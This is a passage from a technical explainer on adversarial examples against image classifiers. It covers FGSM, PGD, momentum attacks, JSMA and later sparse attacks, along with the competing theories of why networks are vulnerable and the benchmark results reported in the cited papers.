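For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker lowers the loss for that class by computing x − ε × sign(∇J(x, t)). In both versions the attacker then clips the result, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. On MNIST, where most of each image is black background, clipping can cancel a good part of the perturbation because black pixels can't get darker.

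The straight-line approximation gives exactly the right perturbation when the score is linear. Suppose a linear classifier with one weight for each of 784 pixels tells 3s from 7s, and a logistic function turns its score into a probability for the correct digit. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.05 and ε is 0.25, FGSM lowers the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8. Ignoring clipping, an image with a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98 ends up with a score of −5.8 and a probability of 0.003. If the attacker instead moved each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. The typical shift, one standard deviation, would be 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, which takes the score from 4 to about 3.65 or 4.35. The two perturbations are the same size under all three distances, but FGSM's has 28 times the effect. This is why networks that tolerate random noise can still fail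 under a much smaller deliberate change.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on several undefended classifiers. Their softmax classifier was linear, with ten outputs. Their maxout network was a neural network built from linear pieces, and their radial basis function (RBF) network responded strongly only to inputs close to reference points it had learned.

| Classifier | Data | Epsilon | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
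|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression, 3s and 7s only | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, no better than a single network.

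An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10, and the perturbation is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. Their CIFAR-10 figure is not comparable with later ones either, because they rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. They also fooled GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which is too small to notice, but they give only an example and no error rate.

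### Linearity as the cause

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks creates tiny pockets of adversarial examples, scattered densely through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to linearity. In the linear example above, the shift in the score is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of features, so it grows with the number of features while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. A linear model with enough inputs can therefore have adversarial examples, and modern networks behave linearly over much of their range because engineers design them to be easier to train.

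Goodfellow and colleagues offer evidence for the linear view besides the attack's success. When they moved an MNIST image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly, and the model misclassified the image over long, unbroken stretches of the path. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The linear view also explains why different models make the same mistakes, if they all approximate the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The RBF network, which is less linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared errors, and two models could also agree because both learned the same patterns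 from the training images.

The argument that adversarial examples don't lie in small, isolated pockets seems sound. But an attack based on a linear approximation can succeed on any model whose loss rises steeply near the input, so its success doesn't explain why the loss is steep.

### Rival explanations

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument from dimension. Adding pixels increases the shift that an attacker can cause, but it also increases the original score, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16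 per pixel in both cases. The fiftyfold increase in dimension had therefore made the classifier no easier to fool. The test slightly favors their conclusion, since an enlarged image contains more pixels but hardly more information.

They also built a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is either all black or all white. The SVM learns to ignore the noise and add up the pixels in the right half. If an attacker starts with an image whose right half is black and follows the gradient, that half turns grey at the decision boundary and then white, so the image really does belong to the other class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

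Tanay and Griffin focus on the angle of the boundary. Real images occupy only a thin slice of the space of all possible images, and training data do little to constrain the boundary outside that slice. Suppose two classes are centred at −1 and +1 on one feature, while a second feature is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature labels everything correctly, and its boundary lies at a distance of 1 from each class centre. A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature plus ten times the second gives the same labels to all of the data, but its boundary is tilted and lies only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each centre. An attacker can cross it with a small change, almost entirely to the second feature, which looks irrelevant to a person. In one of their calculations, tilting a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle, along a direction in which the data barely vary,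 changed the labels of 0.2% of the examples.

Tanay and Griffin proved their results for linear classifiers, and found that the tilt was strongest in SVMs with too little regularisation, the penalty on overly complicated fits. It is less certain that their explanation applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that common regularisation methods did not make networks significantly less vulnerable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

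In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a sensitive direction need not be irrelevant. They use the term non-robust feature for a pattern that helps predict the class in ordinary images but is so faint that a small perturbation can reverse it. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over faint patterns that predict the class equally well.

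Their best-known experiment starts with an ordinary trained network. They altered each training image slightly until the network assigned it to another class, for instance classifying a dog as a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Finally they trained a new network on only these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. When they had drawn the false classes at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. When they had assigned the false class by a fixed rule, so that everything visible in the image pointed consistently to a wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that real cats share, since the new network had no other consistent source of information about cats. Different networks trained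 on similar data would learn many of the same patterns, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that attacks use them. It doesn't show that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that don't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

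Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how much of the problem non-robust features account for. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. If an adversarial image also changes the outputs of these four, it probably exploits a pattern in the data. If their outputs hardly change, the image exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. They scored each image on a scale where 0 means that the four networks' outputs don't change and 1 means that they change as much as they would if the original were replaced with a real image of the other class.

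On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an ε of 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore account for many of the smallest successful perturbations but almost none at the conventional limit of 8/255. A training method that smooths the loss reduced the share at 3/255 to 16.2% but left the networks' shared features as easy to manipulate as before, which supports treating bugs and shared features as separate weaknesses. Because the five networks have the same architecture, a flaw that comes from the architecture would affect all of them, and the measure could not distinguish it from a pattern in the data.

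Another hypothesis is that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs few features are active and this interference is minor, but an attacker can add up many small interferences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They have only indirect measurements for a real image classifier, because no one knows how to adjust superposition there, and they can't tell how much of the vulnerability it causes.

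Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, after passing everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They predicted the best perturbation from the directions of the features in that layer. Actual attacks matched it closely, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Those networks were still linear, so the finding agrees with Tanay and Griffin's result with black and white images.

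The match was looser in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues measured how attacks changed the scores of uninvolved classes and compared these changes with the ones that interference predicts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, which also cut ordinary accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16 and accuracy was 89.3%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

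These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. The linear explanation is right that many small coordinated changes add up, and FGSM relies on this. But the linear explanation doesn't establish which directions a network will be sensitive to. Current evidence suggests that this depends on the patterns in the data, on how the network packs its features together, and sometimes on chance effects in a single training run.

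### Many small steps

FGSM measures the gradient at the original input and assumes that it stays the same throughout the box. On a curved loss it doesn't. Suppose that changing two features by u and v changes the loss by

u − 0.1v + 4uv,

and that ε is 0.25. At the starting point the derivatives are 1 and −0.1, so FGSM raises the first feature and lowers the second, each by 0.25. The straight-line approximation predicts an increase of 0.275. The actual increase is 0.025, because the product term has cancelled nearly all of it.

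An attacker who moves by 0.05 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step raises the loss much more. After the first step, u = 0.05 and v = −0.05, and the derivative for the second feature is −0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.1. This derivative is now positive, so the attacker raises both features from then on. The first reaches its limit after five steps and the second after seven. At that corner of the box the loss has risen by 0.475, 19 times as much as under FGSM. The attack takes seven gradient computations instead of one.

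Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. With x₀ equal to the original input, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α × sign(∇J(xₖ, y)) ).

Clip returns each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range. FGSM needs only the second restriction, since one step of size ε can't move a pixel further than ε. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level out of 255 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives ten steps when ε is 8 levels. They also gave a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually something quite different, such as an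 aeroplane.

They compared the methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest ε, 2 levels. Accuracy then fell almost no further until ε reached 32 levels, and it approached zero only near 128, where people can no longer recognise the images either. The basic iterative method did more damage at every ε below 48, and the least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε. A curved loss would be expected to produce this pattern, because a gradient measured at the original image predicts the loss poorly far from that image.

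Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the form that became standard, through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the description that *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) gives, it is the iterated sign method with a random starting point. For the L-infinity distance, the attacker does the following:

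1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each feature, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
4. Return any feature that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and clip to the valid range again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
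6. Start again from a new random point as often as the budget allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Step 4 is the projection. For the L2 distance, the attacker moves a distance α along the gradient itself, then shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. Biggio and colleagues' attack had already combined gradient steps with a projection. They ran it on a detector's score and used the mimicry term to help it out of flat regions, whereas PGD relies on random starts. Random starts help because the loss may have several peaks inside the box, and a climb that always begins at the original image always ends on the same one. The gradient may also be misleading at the original image but informative a short distance away.

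Mądry and colleagues treat the attack as one half of an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the allowed input with the highest loss, and the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even there, which is the basis of training on PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues propose security against any "first-order adversary", an attacker who relies on gradients, as a broad and natural goal. Running PGD against a model tests for this security but, like any attack, can't prove that the model has it.

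How thoroughly PGD searches depends on its settings, which vary from paper to paper. Crawford and colleagues ran 100 steps of ε/10, enough to cross the box five times. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 steps of ε/4 from each of five starting points, or 250 gradient computations per image. A robust accuracy "under PGD" therefore means little without the number of steps, their size and the number of restarts.

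The extra steps also seem to change what happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder to count the active features in an ImageNet classifier. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into a small number of learned features. In the classifier's last stage, FGSM images activated 2% more features than clean images, while PGD images activated 2.8 times as many as clean images. The counts depend on how well the autoencoder captures the network's real features, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that repeated steps exploit interactions in the deeper layers that a single step barely uses.

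Iteration has a drawback for an attacker who can't see the target model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that iterated examples transfer to other models less well than FGSM examples do. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) traces the problem to the greedy way in which the iterated method follows each new gradient, which can leave it on a poor local peak. The remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients, starting from zero:

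mₖ₊₁ = μ × mₖ + ∇J(xₖ, y) / ‖∇J(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α × sign(mₖ₊₁) ).

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count, and setting it to 0 gives the basic iterative method. The method divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries so that one steep spot on the loss doesn't outweigh all the other steps. If μ is 1 and the scaled derivatives for a pixel in three successive steps are 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, the total is still 0.04 and the pixel keeps moving the same way, whereas the basic method would reverse it at the third step. The perturbation therefore follows directions that hold over a longer stretch of the loss, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports that it remains transferable as the number of steps increases. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes a later variant that uses Nesterov's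 method, in which the attacker moves ahead along the accumulated direction and computes the next gradient there.

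## Forward derivatives and adversarial saliency maps

FGSM and PGD may change every pixel of an image, but none by more than epsilon. Papernot and colleagues instead designed an attack that changes as few features as possible, but may change each completely, for instance by turning a black pixel white. They expected this to suit inputs such as malware files, which are harder to perturb than images. Later papers call the attack the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA.

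### The forward derivative

To choose a few features well, the attacker needs to know how each feature affects each class. The forward derivative is a table of these effects. For a network with M input features and N outputs, its entries are

∂Fⱼ(x)/∂xᵢ, for i = 1 … M and j = 1 … N.

The forward derivative is a Jacobian matrix in which each entry is the derivative of output j with respect to feature i. For MNIST, the matrix has 7,840 entries, ten for each of the 784 pixels.

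Papernot and colleagues compute it from the input layer forwards. Neuron p in layer k multiplies the previous layer's outputs, Hₖ₋₁, by its weights, Wₖₚ, adds a constant, bₖₚ, and passes the total through an activation function, f. By the chain rule, its output Hₖₚ responds to feature i at the rate

∂Hₖₚ/∂xᵢ = f′(Wₖₚ · Hₖ₋₁ + bₖₚ) × (Wₖₚ · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ).

The first factor is how strongly the neuron responds to a change in its total, and the second is the feature's effect on that total. The attacker applies the formula to one layer after another until it gives the derivatives of the outputs. The calculation requires the network's weights and activation functions but no training data. Backpropagation gives the same table one class at a time, so ten backward passes are enough for MNIST's ten classes.

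Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND of its inputs after rounding, so the output should be 1 only if both inputs round to 1. Every neuron uses the logistic function, φ. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the totals of the two hidden neurons and the output neuron, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂x₂ = φ′(z₃) × ( w₃₁ φ′(z₁) w₁₂ + w₃₂ φ′(z₂) w₂₂ ).

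Each term in the bracket follows one path from the second input to the output, through one of the hidden neurons.

For the input (1, 0.37), the network outputs 0.11, which is correct because 0.37 rounds to 0. For (1, 0.43), it outputs 0.95, which is wrong because 0.43 also rounds to 0. Increasing the second coordinate by 0.06 raises the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The slope of φ never exceeds 0.25, so a rise this steep requires large weights, at least 10.6 each if all four are the same size. The derivative is small near (1, 0), so an attacker can infer that an input there will be harder to push over the boundary than one near (1, 0.4).

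The forward derivative describes the network's outputs, whereas FGSM uses the gradient of the loss. The difference is smaller than it looks. Since cross-entropy is −ln F_y, where y is the correct class, its derivative with respect to feature i is

−(1/F_y) × ∂F_y/∂xᵢ.

FGSM's gradient is therefore the part of the forward derivative for the correct class, multiplied by the same number for every feature. Papernot and colleagues describe methods based on the forward derivative as much more powerful than earlier gradient methods. The forward derivative does give the attacker separate information about every class, but JSMA's main novelty is how it uses the derivatives.

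### From derivatives to a saliency map

A saliency map scores each feature by its influence on the output. Researchers had used such maps to visualise which parts of an image a network relies on. Papernot and colleagues adapted them to score how useful each feature is to an attacker who wants the network to choose class t. Write aᵢ for the derivative of the target class with respect to feature i, and bᵢ for the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes. The map for increasing features is

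S⁺(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise.

A feature scores above zero only if increasing it raises the target class and lowers the others taken together. The map for decreasing features reverses the conditions:

S⁻(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0, and |aᵢ| × bᵢ otherwise.

In practice very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack on MNIST searches for pairs. It adds the two pixels' derivatives and applies the same test to the sums. Suppose one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and an other-class derivative of 0.1, while another has −0.5 and −6. The first fails because increasing it raises the other classes' combined output slightly, and the second fails because increasing it lowers the target's output. Together their target derivative is 4.5 and their other-class derivative is −5.9, so the pair passes, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

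The full attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the best.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount, θ. With θ = 1, both turn white whatever their previous shade.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached black or white.
5. Stop if the network now chooses the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached a cap, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

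Like PGD, the attack recomputes the derivatives after every change. But with θ = 1 it cannot undo a change, so a pixel that looked useful early on stays white even if later changes make it unnecessary.

The number of pairs JSMA searches grows with the square of the number of input features. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, few enough that Papernot and colleagues produced each adversarial example in less than a second. For an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations, or 69 billion. When they dropped the pair search, JSMA's success rate fell sharply, so they recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

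### Logits or probabilities

The two pixels in the example above could not have those derivatives if F stood for probabilities. Probabilities sum to 1, so any increase in the target class's probability must equal the total decrease in the others. This makes bᵢ equal to −aᵢ for every feature, and the score of any pixel that qualifies is aᵢ². Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits, which have no fixed sum, because they found that softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the maps less accurate.

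Carlini and Wagner point out a drawback of using logits. If a class has a logit of −100, raising it to −90 leaves its probability practically at zero, but JSMA counts this as a rise of 10 in the other classes. The attack will therefore refuse a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if it also raises the least likely class by 15. Softmax avoids this mistake because it weights each class by its probability:

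∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × ( ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ Fⱼ × ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ ).

A class with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing to the sum. The factor Fₜ in front is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their ranking. On a very confident network, though, Fₜ can be so small that the computer rounds every derivative to zero, and the attack can't rank the features.

Using probabilities also makes the pair search unnecessary. If bᵢ is always −aᵢ, the best pair consists of the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which the attacker can find by sorting. In principle, only the logit version requires the amount of computation that stopped Carlini and Wagner on ImageNet.

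Experiments conflict on whether the logit or softmax version is better. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran both on undefended networks, using the easiest target class for each image. On MNIST, the logit version brightened 52 pixels on average and the softmax version 18. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 42 and 16. Carlini and Wagner, who drew the target class at random, found a smaller gap on MNIST (56 for the logit version and 45 for the softmax version), but on CIFAR-10 the logit version changed fewer values (58 against 110). The better choice probably depends on how confident the network is.

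A compromise is to keep the logits but reduce the influence of unlikely classes. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) introduces a weighted JSMA that does this by multiplying each class's derivative by its probability. The reasoning, which is close to Carlini and Wagner's, is that a probability can't fall below zero, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing down a class that is already at zero.

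### Experiments on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained to 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine wrong digits, 270,000 attempts in all. The attack could only brighten pixels, and could change at most 14.5% of them. Since it changes two pixels per round, it could run for at most 56 rounds and change 112 pixels.

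The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. Results were almost identical on training and test images, so the attack did not depend on whether the network had trained on an image. Raising the cap barely increased the success rate.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, although the successes changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62% on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to misinterpret. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there is much less to darken. With no cap and the easiest target for each image, however, Wiyatno and Xu's softmax version of the darkening attack succeeded on every MNIST image and changed 17 pixels on average.

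Papernot and colleagues also started the attack from a black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result was recognisable as the intended digit, which they took as evidence that the maps find features relevant to each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own, stronger attacks, none of the results were recognisable. Evidently the network can classify an image as the target digit even when no digit is recognisable, and JSMA had added more of the digit's features than the misclassification required.

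### Which digits are easiest to change

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to attack, and images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is roughly the pattern to expect from an attack that can only add white, since it is easier to draw an 8 over a 1 than to hide most of an 8. Papernot and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how the probabilities changed during the attack. The number of pixels needed to move an image out of its original class varied widely, but the number then needed to reach the target was similar for all pairs of original and target digits. Some digits may therefore have been harder to attack because the network was more confident about them.

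To compare pairs of classes, they defined a hardness measure that combines the success rate with the amount of change. They ran the attack under nine caps, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and recorded the success rate, τₖ, and the average share of pixels changed, dₖ, at each cap. The hardness of turning class s into class t is

H(s, t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (dₖ₊₁ + dₖ)/2.

Suppose three caps give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average changes of 1%, 3% and 5%. The hardness is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.4%. A pair that needs more changes to reach the same success rates gets a higher value. If the attack never succeeds on a pair under any cap, the formula gives a hardness of zero, which wrongly ranks the pair as the easiest. This matters little here, because nearly all attempts succeeded under the larger caps.

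To predict hardness without running the attack, Papernot and colleagues propose the adversarial distance, which is 1 minus the share of features with a non-zero score in the first saliency map. In their experiments, they counted pairs of features instead. If few features can help the attacker, the distance is close to 1. The average distance for each pair of classes followed a pattern similar to the hardness measure, and they suggest using the smallest distance over many images and targets to measure a network's robustness. This would be risky because, if gradient masking reduces the derivatives to zero, the saliency map is empty and the distance is 1, even though adversarial examples may still exist.

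### Whether people still read the original digit

Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered digits by showing them to paid participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered images, 90% of images in which the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of images with more changes. The 90% figure is the relevant one for the main experiment, where the attack could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

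The drop from 95.3% to 90% suggests that the alterations also misled people on about one image in twenty, and the 97.10% success rate includes such images. The 90% also averages over images with a few changed pixels and images with about a hundred.

Participants who read a digit correctly may still have noticed that someone had altered it, because a white pixel on a black background is conspicuous. They did not have to say whether an image looked tampered with. Papernot and colleagues also found that neighbouring pixels always differed more in adversarial images than in clean ones, which a program could check.

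Smaller changes to each pixel are less conspicuous, but the attacker has to change more pixels. In another part of the study, participants read altered digits as accurately as the originals when θ was between −0.7 and 0.7, but accuracy fell to about 90% when pixels were turned fully black or white. Wiyatno and Xu measured the trade-off on MNIST with a variant of JSMA. Using steps of 0.1 and limiting each pixel's total change to 0.5 reduced the average L2 distance from 3.04 to 1.71, but raised the number of changed pixels from 15 to 32.

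### Dropping the fixed target and direction

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class in advance and to decide whether to brighten or darken pixels. An attacker who will accept any error has to guess or try every combination. Wiyatno and Xu first removed the need to choose a target. Their non-targeted version lowers the score of the correct class instead of raising the score of a wrong one. To do this by brightening pixels, it applies the S⁻ map to the correct class, because a pixel that would raise that class's score if darkened will lower it if brightened.

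Maximal JSMA also removes the need to choose a direction in advance. In each round, it scores both brightening and darkening every pair of pixels for every class, including the correct one. It makes the highest-scoring change and stops as soon as the label is wrong. It keeps a record of past changes so that it doesn't brighten a pixel and then darken it again.

On undefended MNIST networks, the softmax version of Maximal JSMA changed 14 pixels on average, against 18 for ordinary JSMA with brightening and the easiest target. On CIFAR-10 it changed 19 values against 16, so the wider choice did not always lead to a sparser result, as a greedy search with more options can still make poor choices. The figures for ordinary JSMA come from trying every target and keeping the quickest success, whereas Maximal JSMA needs only one run. Each of its rounds takes more computation, with about three million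 combinations of pixel pair and class to score on MNIST.

### Sparse attacks since JSMA

Later sparse attacks avoid the pair search and can reverse their earlier choices. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, for example, starts with every pixel free to change and gradually reduces the set it can alter. None of these attacks can minimise L0 directly by gradient descent, because L0 counts the changed features. Increasing a change from 0.01 to 0.5 leaves the count the same, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0 lowers the count by one, so the derivative is either zero or undefined.

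Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. If δᵢ is the change to feature i, the approximation is

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09 and an unchanged feature contributes 0. The attack adds this sum, divided by the number of features, to a loss that is at least 1 while the network classifies the input correctly and exactly 0 once it misclassifies it. The attack therefore focuses first on causing an error and then on reducing the number of changes.

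The smooth count alone would leave small changes spread over all the features. After each gradient step, σ-zero therefore cancels every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The attack raises the threshold to remove more changes if the image still fools the network, and lowers it to allow more if not. After a set number of steps, 1,000 in the main experiments, the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changes.

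Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks that try to change as few values in an image as possible, counting each colour value of a pixel separately. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks, σ-zero changed a median of 32 values, compared with 52 for the best of the other fast attacks. Against an ImageNet network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the medians were 23 and 58. A slower attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, came closer to σ-zero, with medians of 34 on CIFAR-10 and 31 on ImageNet. But it took about three minutes per ImageNet image, while σ-zero took under six seconds.

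Sparse-PGD (Zhong and Liu, 2024) changes at most a fixed number of pixels. An earlier method, PGD₀, took ordinary gradient steps and then kept only the permitted number of changes. PGD₀ tends to get stuck, which *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks against image segmentation, attributes to the permitted region not being convex. Two images that each differ from the original in 20 pixels can have a midpoint that differs from it in 40.

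Zhong and Liu split the perturbation into the size of the change at each pixel and a mask of ones and zeros that selects the pixels to change. The attack updates the sizes with PGD's sign steps. For the mask, it gives each pixel a score, adjusts the scores along the gradient, and selects the pixels with the highest scores. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random.

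One version of Sparse-PGD updates the sizes only for the selected pixels, and the other updates them for all pixels, so that a pixel already has a useful value if the mask selects it later. Neither version is always better. Zhong and Liu combine both with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, changing 20 pixels with PGD₀ reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 25.2%. The better version of Sparse-PGD reduced it to 9.0%, and the ensemble to 5.3%.

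After Zhong and Liu trained a network on adversarial examples from Sparse-PGD, the network's gradients were a poor guide to which pixels mattered. The network remained at least 75% accurate under Sparse-PGD, but its accuracy fell to 36.2% under random search.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) traces this failure to an assumption that JSMA also makes, that a derivative can predict the effect of a large change to a pixel. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white, and the loss can curve a great deal in between. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on an undefended network it was slightly negative. These measurements come from searches that had already run for almost 1,000 steps, so they may not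 hold for JSMA's first few choices.

An attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS) addresses this by using the gradient only to propose changes. It starts with a random set of pixels, as many as it is allowed to alter. At each step it proposes swapping some of them for others, and is more likely to choose pixels that rank highly by gradient. The sign of the gradient determines whether each colour value of a new pixel goes to its minimum or maximum. The attack then runs the network on the altered image and keeps the swap only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. In tests on five CIFAR-10 settings, the networks' accuracy was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher when the attack accepted every swap.

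The table gives the share of all test images that each network still classified correctly in that paper's experiments, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD it shows the better of the two versions.

| Network and number of pixels | σ-zero | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended, 5 pixels | 26.7% | 23.5% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
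| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks, 20 pixels | 23.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | 85.8% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended, 50 pixels | 5.7% | 48.2% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Across 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight and matched it on nine, while using less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. It can't replace random search for an attacker without access to gradients.

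The CIFAR-10 figures for σ-zero look surprisingly weak, given that Cinà and colleagues found it better than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. Two differences between the tests may account for much of this. Cinà and colleagues counted changed colour values, whereas the newer test counts changed pixels, so in the newer test an attack that changes one colour value in each of 20 pixels uses as much of its allowance as one that changes all three. Cinà and colleagues also gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, which favours a method that makes quick progress over one that keeps improving.

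## The Carlini and Wagner attacks

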